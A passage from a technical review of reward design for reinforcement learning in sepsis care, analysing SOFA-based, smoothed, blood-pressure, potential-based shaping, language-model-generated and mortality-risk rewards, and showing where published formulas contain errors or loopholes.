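Changing one coefficient in the creatinine formula from the printed 48.889 to 8.889 gives scores close to 1, 2, 3 and 4 at SOFA's cut-offs, which suggests a misprint. The error in the dopamine term gives every patient a circulation score of at least 2, even those who never receive the drug, because the circulation score is the largest of its terms. The printed blood-pressure formula is missing a sign, so its entry is based on the assumption that the formula should be 14 minus a fifth of the pressure.

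The liver formula has a deeper problem. The bilirubin limits in *SOFA Scoring Criteria*, which gives them in µmol/L as well as mg/dL, show what Liu and colleagues apparently intended. With its missing variable restored, the curve passes close to 1, 2, 3 and 4 at 20, 32, 101 and 204 µmol/L, where the SOFA grades change. It behaves badly between those points:

| Bilirubin, µmol/L | SOFA grade | Printed curve, with the variable restored | Straight lines between the same points |
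|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 60 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| 101 | 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 150 | 3 | −2.5 | 3.5 |
| 204 | 3 | 3.9 | 4.0 |

When a patient's bilirubin rises from 60 to 150, liver function is worsening, but the score falls by 6.4 points. The program would receive a reward of +6.4 for that step, more than any real improvement in a single organ could produce. Polynomials often swing like this when the points they pass through are unevenly spaced, so a curve that passes through every cut-off may not rise steadily from one to the next.

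If Liu and colleagues' code used the printed formulas, these errors also affected the training and results. If the code used corrected formulas, the results are unaffected but hard to reproduce from the paper. Anyone reusing cxSOFA should calculate each organ's score over the full range of readings and confirm that it never improves as the reading gets worse. Drawing straight lines between the cut-offs guarantees this. The slope then changes abruptly at each cut-off, but this does not matter for most reinforcement learning algorithms because they use the reward's value, not its derivative.

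### Sigmoid rewards in simulated patients

In the simulated benchmark *MedGym*, Wang and colleagues replaced each step in the SOFA score with a sigmoid so that the reward would also reflect changes between cut-offs. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025), an earlier paper from an overlapping group, used the ordinary SOFA score as its reward, on the grounds that six graded organ systems give more detailed feedback than survival alone.

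The smoothed score omits SOFA's platelet component because too many values were missing, and it replaces PaO₂/FiO₂ with oxygen saturation, with cut-offs at 94, 90, 85 and 80%. Bilirubin and the Glasgow Coma Scale keep their usual cut-offs. The cut-offs for urine output are 500 and 200 mL per day, and those for vasopressor dose are 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25 µg/kg/min.

Using oxygen saturation creates a new shortcut, because the program can raise saturation by giving the simulated patient more oxygen, without any improvement in the lungs. PaO₂/FiO₂ partly corrects for this by dividing by the oxygen supplied.

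A companion study by many of the same researchers gives a more detailed formula. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, combine two sigmoids at each cut-off τ:

α · σ((x − τ)/w₁) + (1 − α) · σ((x − τ)/w₂).

The first width is presumably small and the second large, which would keep part of the jump at the cut-off and add a slope on either side. In the platelet example, with equal weights on widths of 2 and 15, the score would worsen by 0.21 when the count falls from 102 to 99, and by 0.29 when it falls from 140 to 110. The definition gives no values for α or the widths, so a reader cannot tell how smooth the reward is.

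The printed formula also scores some readings in the wrong direction. It adds points as a reading rises, so good oxygen saturation would count as organ failure. MedGym's version corrects this by giving each variable a sign. If each cut-off is worth one point, as in the companion study, the kidneys can contribute at most 2 points and the total cannot exceed 18, so smoothing also changes how much each organ counts.

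Both studies use the reward

r = −(smoothed SOFA) − λ · (vasopressor dose),

where λ sets the size of the extra vasopressor penalty. With a sigmoid width of 0.02, for example, starting norepinephrine at 0.08 µg/kg/min would add about 1.5 points to the smoothed score before that penalty. Unlike in cxSOFA, the score does not jump at the first trace of the drug. However, the sigmoid at a cut-off of 0 equals 0.5 when the dose is 0, so even a patient on no vasopressor never reaches a score of zero.

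This reward depends on the level of the score, whereas Liu and colleagues reward only its change. MedGym adds up the penalty over time, so five hours at a score of 7 lower the total reward by 35. Suppose two patients improve from 8 to 6 during a 96-hour simulation, one after 24 hours and the other after 48. With no vasopressor penalty, their totals are −624 and −672, so improving 24 hours earlier raises the total by 48. Without discounting, a reward for change would give both patients +2.

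Penalizing the score's level, as Huang and colleagues' reward does, could favor an early death because death would end the penalties. MedGym avoids this problem because every simulation lasts 96 hours. A developer applying the same reward to hospital records would need to add a penalty for death.

The results show how much the smoothed score leaves out. In the companion study, Wang and colleagues tested eight methods on a simulator of one patient. They counted a run as safe if lactate stayed below 8.5 mmol/L after the first 20 hours:

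| Method | Average smoothed SOFA | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| CPO, adaptive timing | 7.85 | 100% |
| PCPO, adaptive timing | 7.92 | 99.6% |
| PCPO, fixed timing | 8.06 | 4.6% |
| TRPO, fixed timing | 8.08 | 0.2% |
| SAC, adaptive timing | 8.92 | 25.8% |

The algorithms CPO and PCPO optimize the reward subject to a limit on lactate, while TRPO and SAC have no such limit. The scores of a method with nearly perfect safety and one with almost none differ by about 0.2 points, and the method with the worst score is safer than two with better scores. Smoothing the SOFA curve cannot limit lactate, because lactate is not part of SOFA.

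MedGym's larger test, on simulators of 70 held-out patients, found smaller differences in the same direction. The policy with the lowest average score (5.39) left lactate at or above 4 mmol/L for 9.3 of the 96 hours. Another policy, also trained with a safety limit, scored 5.55 but reduced this time to 3.2 hours. Both policies had access to a model of the individual patient, which a real program would not have at the start of treatment.

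Neither study provides evidence that smoothing itself helped. Their sepsis experiments compare algorithms, the timing of decisions and models of individual patients, but every policy learned from a smoothed reward. Testing the effect of smoothing would require training the same algorithm in the same simulator with the original stepped reward.

### Rewarding blood pressure

A designer can also base the reward on a measured variable that is already continuous, instead of on SOFA. *Analysis of Reward Formulation Based on Mean Arterial Pressure in Reinforcement Learning* (Drudi, Mollura and Barbieri, 2023) compared two models on 20,496 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. One model's reward was based only on survival to 90 days, and the other's added a penalty whenever mean arterial pressure fell below 65 mmHg.

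The 95% lower bound on the policy's estimated value was 88.64 with the pressure penalty and 86.01 without it. The penalty can only reduce the reward, so more generous scoring does not explain the higher bound. Lower variability might, because it raises the lower bound even if the estimate itself stays the same. The comparison is therefore encouraging, but it does not show that more patients would survive.

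Among patients with low blood pressure, the policy trained with the penalty gave less fluid and chose high vasopressor doses more often. This is predictable because the reward does not reflect reduced blood flow to the organs while blood pressure looks normal. The SOFA circulation grade has the opposite bias because it penalizes starting norepinephrine.

Monitors record blood pressure frequently, and it responds to treatment within the same step, so the program gets feedback on individual doses. Drudi and colleagues attribute their result to this more frequent feedback. However, the intermediate reward no longer reflects failing kidneys, lungs or liver. Komorowski and colleagues avoided targets like blood pressure in the AI Clinician because they feared this would worsen survival.

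Drudi and colleagues' penalty also has a cut-off. It applies at a pressure of 64 mmHg but not at 66, so a continuous measurement can still produce a stepped reward.

MedGym includes a smoother version for a second task, the treatment of acute low blood pressure. It uses 3,910 artificial hospital stays that a neural network generated from MIMIC-III. The pressure part of the reward is +1 anywhere from 65 to 80 mmHg. Outside that range it is

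1 − (distance from the range / 12.5)²,

with a minimum of −2. Two penalties are subtracted: 0.8 times the square of the vasopressor dose, as a fraction of the maximum dose, and 0.5 for each mmol/L of lactate above 2.

| Mean arterial pressure, mmHg | Pressure reward |
|---|---|
| 72 | 1 |
| 62 | 0.94 |
| 55 | 0.36 |
| 50 | −0.44 |
| 43 | −2 |
| 30 | −2 |

Under this formula, a rise in blood pressure can offset the penalty for vasopressor use. If lactate stays the same, raising the pressure from 55 to 65 mmHg gains 0.64, enough to offset a dose of up to 89% of the maximum. Raising it from 62 to 65 gains only 0.06, enough to offset up to 27%. The score is flat from 65 to 80, which removes any incentive to keep increasing the dose once the pressure is adequate. But the lower limit of −2 creates another open-ended bin, in which a fall from 43 to 30 mmHg adds no penalty.

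In tests on ten held-out artificial patients, two policies trained on the whole population produced average pressures of 78 and 75 mmHg, both within the target range. Yet the pressure was below 65 mmHg almost half the time. Some patients' pressures were well above the range and others' were well below it, so an average can hide the failures that the reward should prevent.

*medDreamer* (2025) uses target ranges to reward ventilator settings that keep oxygen saturation and mean blood pressure within acceptable limits, but its sepsis reward keeps the usual formula based on changes in SOFA and lactate. A target range is easier to defend when the treatment is meant to control the measured variable directly, as a ventilator controls oxygenation. In sepsis, blood pressure is only one of several things the doses affect.

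### Equal changes may not matter equally

A smooth curve fills in scores between SOFA's cut-offs but still relies on those cut-offs. In cxSOFA, a fall in PaO₂/FiO₂ from 400 to 300 adds one point, as does a fall from 200 to 100. A fall in platelets from 50 to 20 also adds about one point. The fitting procedure does not test whether these changes are equally dangerous, and SOFA's designers did not need each point to represent the same increase in risk.

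SOFA-2 shows how much depends on that choice. Applying the cxSOFA method to its cut-offs, with straight lines between them, would give different penalties for the same changes:

| Change | Curve through the original cut-offs | Curve through the SOFA-2 cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| PaO₂/FiO₂ from 400 to 300 | 1 | 0 |
| PaO₂/FiO₂ from 150 to 75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Platelets from 100 to 50 | 1 | 2 |

The two curves are equally smooth, but one gives the platelet fall twice as much weight as the other. To justify the spacing, a designer would need data on how the risk of death or lasting harm changes along each scale. Even then, the designer could not tell from the risk at a given reading how much a patient benefits when treatment changes that reading.

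### Measurement noise

Laboratory results and monitor readings vary even when a patient is stable. Small variations in the middle of a SOFA bin do not change the grade, but with a continuous score they all affect the reward.

A continuous score does not necessarily make the reward noisier overall. Suppose repeated platelet counts in a stable patient vary with a standard deviation of 5, and patients are spread evenly across bins 50 units wide. The difference between two counts has a standard deviation of 7.1. On a linear score that changes by one point per 50 units, the noise in each reward has a standard deviation of 0.14. With a stepped score, about 89% of rewards are zero and the other 11% are a full point up or down, which gives a standard deviation of 0.34. Bins reduce noise for patients near the middle of a bin but increase it for those near a cut-off, and on average they make the reward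 noisier.

Smoothing adds noise where SOFA is flat over a wide range of healthy readings. With the corrected coefficient, the cxSOFA kidney curve starts to rise well below SOFA's first cut-off. Creatinine values of 70 and 85 µmol/L (0.8 and 0.96 mg/dL) can both be normal, and both get a SOFA grade of 0. But a rise from the first to the second adds 0.22 points to cxSOFA, as much as a 22-point fall in PaO₂/FiO₂.

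Shorter time steps make measurement error a bigger problem for rewards based on change. If platelets fall steadily by 30 over a day, the true change is 5 in four hours and 1.25 in one hour, but the error in each count stays the same. When training MedGym's simulator, Wang and colleagues excluded intervals shorter than three minutes because measurement noise dominated the differences between readings.

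A designer can restore a flat region over the healthy range, as MedGym does for blood pressure, or average several readings before calculating the score. The flat region hides early decline within normal limits. Averaging delays the response to a sudden change, and it blurs the effect of a treatment if the readings come from both before and after a dose.

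## Combining step-by-step rewards with survival

Severity scores, even continuous ones, measure organ function, but the main aim of treatment is survival. Survival gives only one result per patient, so most designers combine it with a severity score that they can update every few hours. These frequent rewards may only speed up learning, or they may change which policy is optimal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. Other extra rewards can lead to bad policies. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, cites an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it collected rewards by riding in circles around the starting point. The capped lactate term in the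 Raghu reward has a similar loophole.

### How the terms cancel

The designer first chooses a function Φ of the state, called the potential, which is higher for better states. The extra reward for a step from state s to state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the same discount factor that the program uses in training. The designer adds F to the original reward, such as +100 for survival and −100 for death. This method is called potential-based shaping. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

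Over three steps, with discounting, the extra rewards add up to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀.

Φ₁ and Φ₂ each appear twice with opposite signs, so they cancel. The same happens over any number of steps N, and the patient's return becomes

original return + γᴺ · Φ(last state) − Φ(first state).

The potential of the first state is fixed before the first dose, so it can't favour any treatment. But treatment affects how the patient ends up, so the potential of the last state can favour some treatments over others. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore requires a potential of zero wherever a record ends. Every policy's expected return from a given state then shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

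The learning equation gives the same result. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging shows that the new Q-values are

Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Since Φ(s) is the same for every dose in a state, the differences in value between doses do not change. Nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

The guarantee has several conditions:

- The potential must depend only on information in the state. It can also depend on time if the state includes the time.
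- The discount factor in F must match the one in training.
- The potential must be zero at the end of each record. If the process never ends, it is enough for γ to be below 1 and the potential to stay within fixed limits.

Grześ shows that shaping can favor the wrong ending when the end potential is not zero. In one example, the first ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. For any discount factor above about 0.1, the second ending gets the higher shaped reward. Setting the last shaping reward to zero, instead of the last potential, only moves the problem to the step before.

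Hospital records often stop at a fixed time, such as 48 hours after onset, and the condition applies there too. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that when the number of steps is limited, a term for the final state remains in the return.

Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Without further knowledge of how states follow one another, a designer can't rule out that an extra reward of any other form will change the best policy. Such a reward won't necessarily do so in sepsis, and it may still produce a good policy without the guarantee.

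### A temporary deterioration

Suppose two patients survive. One has SOFA scores of 8, 8 and 8 at three successive times, and the other has scores of 8, 14 and 8. If the reward at each step is the fall in the score, the rewards are 0 and 0 for the first patient and −6 and +6 for the second. Without discounting, both sum to zero, so the second patient's temporary deterioration does not affect the return.

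With a discount factor of 0.99, the result depends on whether the reward includes γ. These totals leave out the survival reward and any correction at the end of the record:

| Reward for each step | Scores 8, 8, 8 | Scores 8, 14, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the score, no discounting | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in the score, discounted at 0.99 | 0 | −0.06 |
| Shaping form with Φ = −SOFA, discounted at 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

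The plain difference leaves a small penalty because the recovery comes one step later and counts for 1% less. In effect, the plain difference is the shaping reward minus 1% of the new score at each step. If the second patient had stayed at 14 for ten steps (40 hours) before recovering, the total would be −0.57, still a smaller penalty than for a one-point rise that never reverses.

With a continuous score, a rise from 7.6 to 13.9 and a fall back to 7.6 also cancel out, because the rewards are differences between scores, whatever the size of the steps. A continuous score does distinguish a patient who ends at 7.6 from one who ends at 8.4, but only because their final scores differ.

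The cancellation is reasonable if survival is the only aim. If such deteriorations cause deaths, the survival reward will reflect this across many patients. But a survivor may have lasting weakness that neither the final score nor the survival reward measures. To discourage the deterioration itself, the designer has to penalize time spent at a high score. This penalty changes the aim of treatment and needs its own clinical justification.

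### What happens at the end of the record

With Φ = −SOFA and no discounting, each ordinary step earns the fall in the score. At the last step, the potential becomes zero, so the program receives the patient's last score as a positive reward:

| SOFA scores and outcome | Shaping rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, survives | 0, 0, +8 | 8 |
| 8, 14, 8, survives | −6, +6, +8 | 8 |
| 8, 6, 4, survives | +2, +2, +4 | 8 |
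| 8, 12, 16, dies | −4, −4, +16 | 8 |

The reward of +16 at the moment of death only cancels the penalties that the patient's high score has caused. The separate reward for the outcome still applies. With +15 for survival and −15 for death, each survivor's total is 23 and the total for the patient who died is −7.

Without the correction at the end, the shaping totals would be 0, 0, +4 and −8. Training would then reward a low final score in its own right, as well as survival.

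### Testing the published rewards

Riachi and colleagues point out that the Raghu reward does not have the shaping form. Its SOFA term lacks the discount factor, although this matters little. The final SOFA score also stays in the return, with each point worth as much as 0.4 percentage points of survival. The penalty for an unchanged score and the lactate term also break the shaping form.

The penalty for an unchanged score gives a fluctuating patient a higher reward than a stable one. Scores of 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 earn −0.1, while scores of 8, 9, 8, 9, 8 earn 0. The lactate term favours slower recovery because the formula caps each change separately. A fall from 10 to 2 mmol/L earns 10.2 more over eight equal steps than in a single step, which adds as much expected reward as raising the chance of survival by 34 percentage points.

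A designer could repair this reward by dropping the penalty for unchanged scores and capping the lactate level instead of its change. One suitable potential would be

Φ = −0.125 · SOFA − 2 · tanh(lactate / 5),

with a value of zero at the end and the usual ±15 for the outcome. A rise and fall in lactate would then cancel, whatever the speed.

Several other rewards also add something to survival, even without discounting:

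| Reward | What else affects the return |
|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues | Final SOFA, steps with an unchanged score, speed of lactate changes |
| Wu and colleagues | Final SOFA |
| Liu and colleagues | Final SOFA or cxSOFA in survivors, last score before the final step in patients who die |
| Huang and colleagues | Final SOFA and time spent above or below a score of 6, with no separate survival reward |
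| Luo and colleagues | NEWS2 added up over the stay |

Komorowski and colleagues' reward adds nothing, because it consists only of survival and death.

Liu and colleagues' cxSOFA reward, which has a penalty of 15 for death but no bonus for survival, gives the final score the most influence. Without discounting, a survivor's return is the first score minus the final one. Suppose patients start at a score of 8, and those who die have a score of 12 before the last step:

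| | Survival | Final score of survivors | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 98% | 5 | 2.56 |
| Treatment B | 95% | 3 | 3.80 |

Treatment B earns a higher reward, although more than twice as many patients die with it. With numbers like these, lowering survivors' final scores by one point offsets about 4 percentage points of extra mortality. Liu and colleagues report a baseline mortality of only 1.83%, so small differences in survivors' scores can easily outweigh the deaths.

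Adding a bonus of 15 for survival would reduce this exchange rate to about 2.6 percentage points per SOFA point, but the final score would still count. Some clinicians may want it to count, since a patient who leaves with failing kidneys has not fully recovered. If so, the designer should choose its weight deliberately.

Liu and colleagues also split very long records into segments. If their program treats the end of a segment as the end of treatment, the score at that arbitrary point in the stay becomes part of the training objective too.

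### When SOFA and cxSOFA favour different policies

If two treatments give the same chance of survival, an uncorrected reward for score changes chooses between them by the final score. SOFA and cxSOFA can then disagree. Suppose survivors end with these readings, all other organs are normal and the patients started from the same condition:

| Treatment | PaO₂/FiO₂ | Platelets | Final SOFA | Final cxSOFA |
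|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 210 | 102 | 3 | 2.84 |
| B | 290 | 99 | 4 | 2.09 |

Treatment A scores higher under the SOFA reward because the patient's final platelet count is just above a cut-off. Treatment B scores higher under the cxSOFA reward because the patient's final oxygenation is much better. If the potential were set to zero at the end, the final scores would not affect the return, and the two treatments would tie under both rewards.

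The choice of score also matters if the reward penalizes the level of the score at every step, because those penalties do not cancel. In the correct shaping form, SOFA, cxSOFA, and even a clinically wrong potential all lead to the same best policy. A poor potential can still slow learning or, when there is too little data, lead to a worse policy.

### Why the potential still matters with limited records

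The theorem is about exact Q-values, but a program starts with rough estimates and improves them. With a survival reward alone, the first pass through the records changes only the values of the last decisions. Each later pass moves that information one step back, so in an 18-step record the outcome can take 18 passes to affect the value of the first dose. A good potential gives useful feedback on every dose in the first pass.

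The ideal potential is the best expected return from each state. With that potential, the remaining values under the best policy would all be zero, and the program would only have to learn how much worse the other doses are. Riachi and colleagues suggest basing the potential on an estimate of the patient's risk of death. If each SOFA point raised that risk by 3 percentage points, the matching weight with a reward of ±15 would be 0.9 per point, about seven times the weight that Raghu and colleagues used. Raghu and colleagues kept their step-by-step rewards small so that they would not outweigh survival, but rewards in the shaping form do not need to be kept small for this reason.

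Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the Q-values at the potential. This limits what shaping can do with a fixed set of hospital records. The AI Clinician, for example, calculates the best policy for its table of clusters exactly, so its starting values don't matter. Adding a potential based on the cluster would not change its recommendations, however few patients were in the data.

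A neural network, however, never fits all the values exactly. The potential changes the numbers the network has to fit, and therefore its errors. Even a small error can change the recommended dose if two doses have similar values. Continuous scores may help, because a SOFA-based potential jumps when a platelet count moves from 101 to 99. The jump cancels over the whole record but still adds noise to individual updates. Liu and colleagues' results can't show how much this matters, because both of their rewards still included the final score.

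Common programming choices can also break the cancellation. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that theory and practice often diverge in systems that use neural networks or rescale rewards. For example, a developer might limit every reward to between −1 and 1 to keep training stable. Scores of 8, 14, 11, 8 would then earn −1, +1 and +1, so a temporary deterioration would earn a net reward of +1. Limits on the Q-values cause a similar problem unless the developer shifts those limits by the potential.

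Combining clusters with a potential based on individual readings can also bias the comparison between doses. Patients in one cluster may have SOFA scores of 7 and 9, so Φ differs within a single state. If doctors gave one dose mainly to the sicker patients, that dose could look better or worse than the others for that reason alone. Using each cluster's average SOFA score as its potential would avoid this.

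### Potentials written by a language model

Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to design potentials for three intensive-care treatments. Their system, medR, works in three stages:

1. The model receives summary statistics for each variable, including how often it is missing and how strongly it correlates with death and with treatment. It selects the most useful variables in repeated runs, the system takes a majority vote, and clinicians check the result. For sepsis, the selection was SOFA, lactate, base excess (a measure of acid in the blood), urine output, mean blood pressure and heart rate.
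2. The model writes 20 candidate reward functions as computer code.
3. The system scores each candidate on past patients and picks the one with the best balance of three measures.

Xu and colleagues call the three parts of the reward survival, confidence and competence. The survival part scores how close each reading is to a healthy range. The confidence part reduces the weight of old measurements, and the competence part subtracts a cost for higher doses. The reward is

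r = γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t) − λ · (dose cost),

where Φ combines the health scores with the confidence weights and shrinks as the stay gets longer, to discourage unnecessarily long stays. In the sample code for sepsis, the weight of a measurement falls to 37% after six hours, and the whole potential halves every 48 hours.

Each of the three selection measures is the correlation between a patient's total reward and another quantity. The survival measure uses a combination of survival and a stable SOFA score, the confidence measure uses how recent the measurements are, and the competence measure uses the improvement in the patient's readings minus a penalty for the dose. As printed, the survival measure gives credit when SOFA stays within 2 points of its admission value in either direction, so a patient who improves from 12 to 4 would lose that credit.

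Xu and colleagues tested medR on 7,501 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-IV, 2,168 patients on ventilators from eICU and 857 patients on continuous dialysis from an Amsterdam database. All three tasks used one-hour steps. They compared medR with hand-written rewards for survival, for physiological changes and for both. They also tested two simpler uses of language models. In one, the model read the whole record, including the outcome, and divided a reward of +15 or −15 among the steps. In the other, it wrote a reward function from a single prompt.

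They then estimated each policy's return by giving more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembled the policy's choices. Higher values, closer to zero, are better:

| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clinicians' treatment) | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Physiological changes only | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
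| Both | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| Language model divides the outcome reward | −17.9 | −20.7 | −39.0 |
| Language model writes code from one prompt (better of two models) | −15.2 | −22.0 | −39.9 |
| medR with GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

The paper's main result is that medR improved on clinicians' scores by 77.3%, 66.7% and 60.3%. But in sepsis, the ordinary SOFA reward achieved 75.9%, and its confidence interval overlaps medR's. In dialysis, medR and the survival-only reward performed almost equally. medR's clearest advantage over the hand-written rewards was in ventilation.

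Xu and colleagues compared all the policies on one scale, using a reward generated by another language model, DeepSeek-R1. The scores therefore measure how well each policy did by that reward, not survival. A policy trained on survival would be at a disadvantage if the reward mainly reflects physiology.

In sepsis, the policies agreed with clinicians at nearly the same rate. Among survivors, the policy trained with medR matched the clinician's combination of doses 27.7% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the policy trained with the SOFA reward.

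Xu and colleagues also removed parts of medR in turn. In sepsis, removing the potential difference lowered the correlation on the survival measure from 0.68 to 0.44. In ventilation, it lowered the confidence measure from 0.82 to 0.24. This suggests that rewarding changes mattered for these measures, but medR had also used the same measures to select its rewards.

medR has no survival reward, so the shaping theorem does not guarantee that optimizing medR optimizes survival. Xu and colleagues left that reward out because, they argue, some patients survive poor treatment and others die despite good treatment. When medR is summed over a patient's stay, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the return depends on the patient's first and last condition and the dose penalty. Setting the final potential to zero would not help, because the dose penalty would then be the only term that treatment affects,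 and the best policy would be to give no drugs.

Even with the final potential left in, the sample sepsis code gives little weight to recovery late in the stay. With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, the best possible condition at hour 72 adds only 0.17 to the return, while giving the lowest vasopressor dose for the first three hours subtracts 0.19. Unless the developer assigns death a potential of zero, an early death can add more than a perfect recovery at hour 72. For example, death at hour 10 with a potential of 0.3 before the time reduction adds 0.23. The learning algorithm limits these incentives by keeping the policy close to recorded treatment. The sample code also uses an undefined quantity and cannot run as printed, so the experiments may have used different code.

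The confidence part addresses the problem of old measurements, but in the sample code it also raises the potential directly when measurements are recent. A new blood test can therefore increase the reward for whichever dose the patient was receiving, even if the result has not changed. The 46 listed inputs to the sepsis policy do not include the age of each measurement, so the program cannot attribute the change in reward to the new test.

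The language model was also instructed to exclude variables that directly reflect treatment, but it selected SOFA, which includes vasopressor use. As in MedGym, the reward can therefore penalize vasopressors twice, through the SOFA score and the dose penalty.

A designer could still use a language model to write a potential and add it to an ordinary survival reward. If the potential is zero at the end of each episode and the state includes measurement ages and elapsed time, a medically inaccurate potential could slow learning but would not change the theoretically best policy. Any dose penalty would remain a separate choice for clinicians.

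## Learning the reward from outcomes, clinicians' choices or notes

Instead of choosing cut-offs and weights by hand, a designer can have a program learn the reward from hospital records. The records show who died, which doses clinicians chose and what doctors wrote when the patient left. A reward learned from any of these can vary continuously with the readings, but it also depends on an assumption about the records:

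| Learned from | Reward | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | A fall in the predicted risk of death | The prediction still holds when treatment changes |
| Clinicians' choices | Whatever makes the recorded doses look like good decisions | Clinicians usually chose well |
| Discharge summaries | A total that ranks patients as the notes do | The notes reflect the effect of the doses, not just how the stay ended |

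### Predicted risk of death

Parbhoo, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models*, studied 18,200 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III. They wanted to reduce deaths but needed feedback before the end of the stay. On the advice of clinicians, they trained a model to predict death in hospital and used its prediction as a cost at every four-hour step. If p is the predicted probability of death, the cost is the log odds:

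cost = log(p / (1 − p)).

The cost is 0 at a risk of 50%, negative below that and positive above it. Parbhoo and colleagues trained the risk model on a separate group of patients, because a model trained on the same patients could have partly memorised who died, and the cost would then have contained information that was not in the readings.

Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reward the change in log odds instead:

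r = log odds before the step − log odds after it.

(The printed formula multiplies one term by an extra probability, apparently by mistake.) The two versions treat the same step differently:

| Predicted risk of death | Cost at the end of the step | Reward for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | −2.20 | 0 |
| Falls from 20% to 10% | −2.20 | +0.81 |
| Falls from 60% to 50% | 0 | +0.41 |
| Falls from 2% to 1% | −4.60 | +0.70 |

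Peng and colleagues chose log odds because the predicted probabilities varied over a fairly small range. Log odds give a lot of weight to patients whose risk of death is already low. In the last two rows, lowering the probability of death by one percentage point earns a larger reward than lowering it by ten, although the larger fall would prevent ten times as many deaths.

This can change which treatment looks best. Suppose one dose leaves every patient with a 10% risk of death, while another leaves half with a 1% risk and half with 25%. The second dose leads to more deaths (13% on average), but its average log odds are lower (−2.85 compared with −2.20), so both versions of the reward favour it.

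A cost function based on the level of risk can favour an early death, as handmade penalties on a score's level can, because a patient at 60% risk adds a penalty of 0.41 per step until the record ends. It can also discourage early discharge, because a patient at 10% risk adds a reward of 2.20 for every step in hospital. Parbhoo and colleagues' program plans only five steps (20 hours) ahead, which limits both effects, but their cost function has no separate term for survival.

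When the reward is based on changes in the log odds, the total depends only on the first and last values, apart from discounting, so the program learns to lower the predicted risk in the final window. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from lowering mortality, and say they could not have evaluated their policies reliably on mortality itself.

How a designer trains the risk model can also affect the reward. Peng and colleagues used batches with equal numbers of survivors and non-survivors, although 88% of their patients survived. This raises all the log odds of death by about 2, so a true risk of 12% appears as 50%. The extra 2 cancels if the reward is based on changes in the log odds, but in a reward based on the level of risk, it would turn the bonus for many low-risk patients into a penalty.

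Peng and colleagues estimated a return of 3.76 for clinicians' treatment and up to 5.72 for their best policy. Since both start from the same patients, the difference of about 2 means the final odds of death would be roughly seven times lower. Different doses of fluid and vasopressor are unlikely to have such a large effect. In some resamples of the test data, the new policy did worse than clinicians.

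### How treatment patterns affect the prediction

Riachi and colleagues object that a patient's predicted risk depends on the treatment clinicians later gave. Suppose only 12% of patients with a mean arterial pressure of 60 mmHg die, because doctors nearly always start norepinephrine promptly. The model learns that a pressure of 60 carries a 12% risk. If a new policy left these patients untreated, perhaps 40% would die, but the reward would still be based on 12%. Later readings may show the harm, but only if it appears before the record ends.

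The model can also wrongly attribute deaths to treatment. If 30% of patients on norepinephrine die and 10% of the others do, a model that takes the dose as an input may raise a patient's predicted risk from 10% to 30% when the drug is started. The reward for that step would be −1.35, even if the drug was the right choice. Peng and colleagues list both the vasopressor dose and the SOFA score among their patient attributes. If their risk model used these, its reward had the same fault as the handmade SOFA rewards.

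A reading can predict death without causing it. Albumin, a blood protein, is often low in severe illness, so a model may associate a rise in albumin with a lower risk of death. But some fluids used to treat sepsis contain albumin, and giving them raises both the reading and the reward, whether or not the patient benefits.

A model can predict outcomes very well under clinicians' treatment and still be wrong about outcomes under a different policy, so more accurate predictions would not solve these problems. It would be safer to use the predicted risk only as a shaping potential, alongside a survival reward.

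*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) describes a partial step in this direction. Its reward combines the fall in a mortality index over each four-hour window with a final reward for the outcome. The index ranks a patient who died above one who survived in 85% of pairs. But the last value of the index before the outcome stays in the return, so lowering the index still raises the return even if the outcome doesn't change.

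### Inferring a reward from recorded doses

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain the treatment clinicians gave. For example, if doctors stop giving fluid when a patient's oxygenation worsens, even though blood pressure is still low, the reward probably has to include both oxygenation and blood pressure.

A common version assumes that clinicians choose better doses more often but sometimes make mistakes. The probability of choosing dose a in state s is

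exp(α · Q(s, a)) / sum of exp(α · Q(s, b)) over all doses b.

The Q-values come from the best policy under a candidate reward, and α sets how reliably clinicians are assumed to pick the better dose. If two doses have Q-values of 2 and 1, the assumed chance that a clinician picks the better one is 73% with α = 1 and 99% with α = 5. The program tries many candidate rewards and favours those that make the recorded doses most probable.

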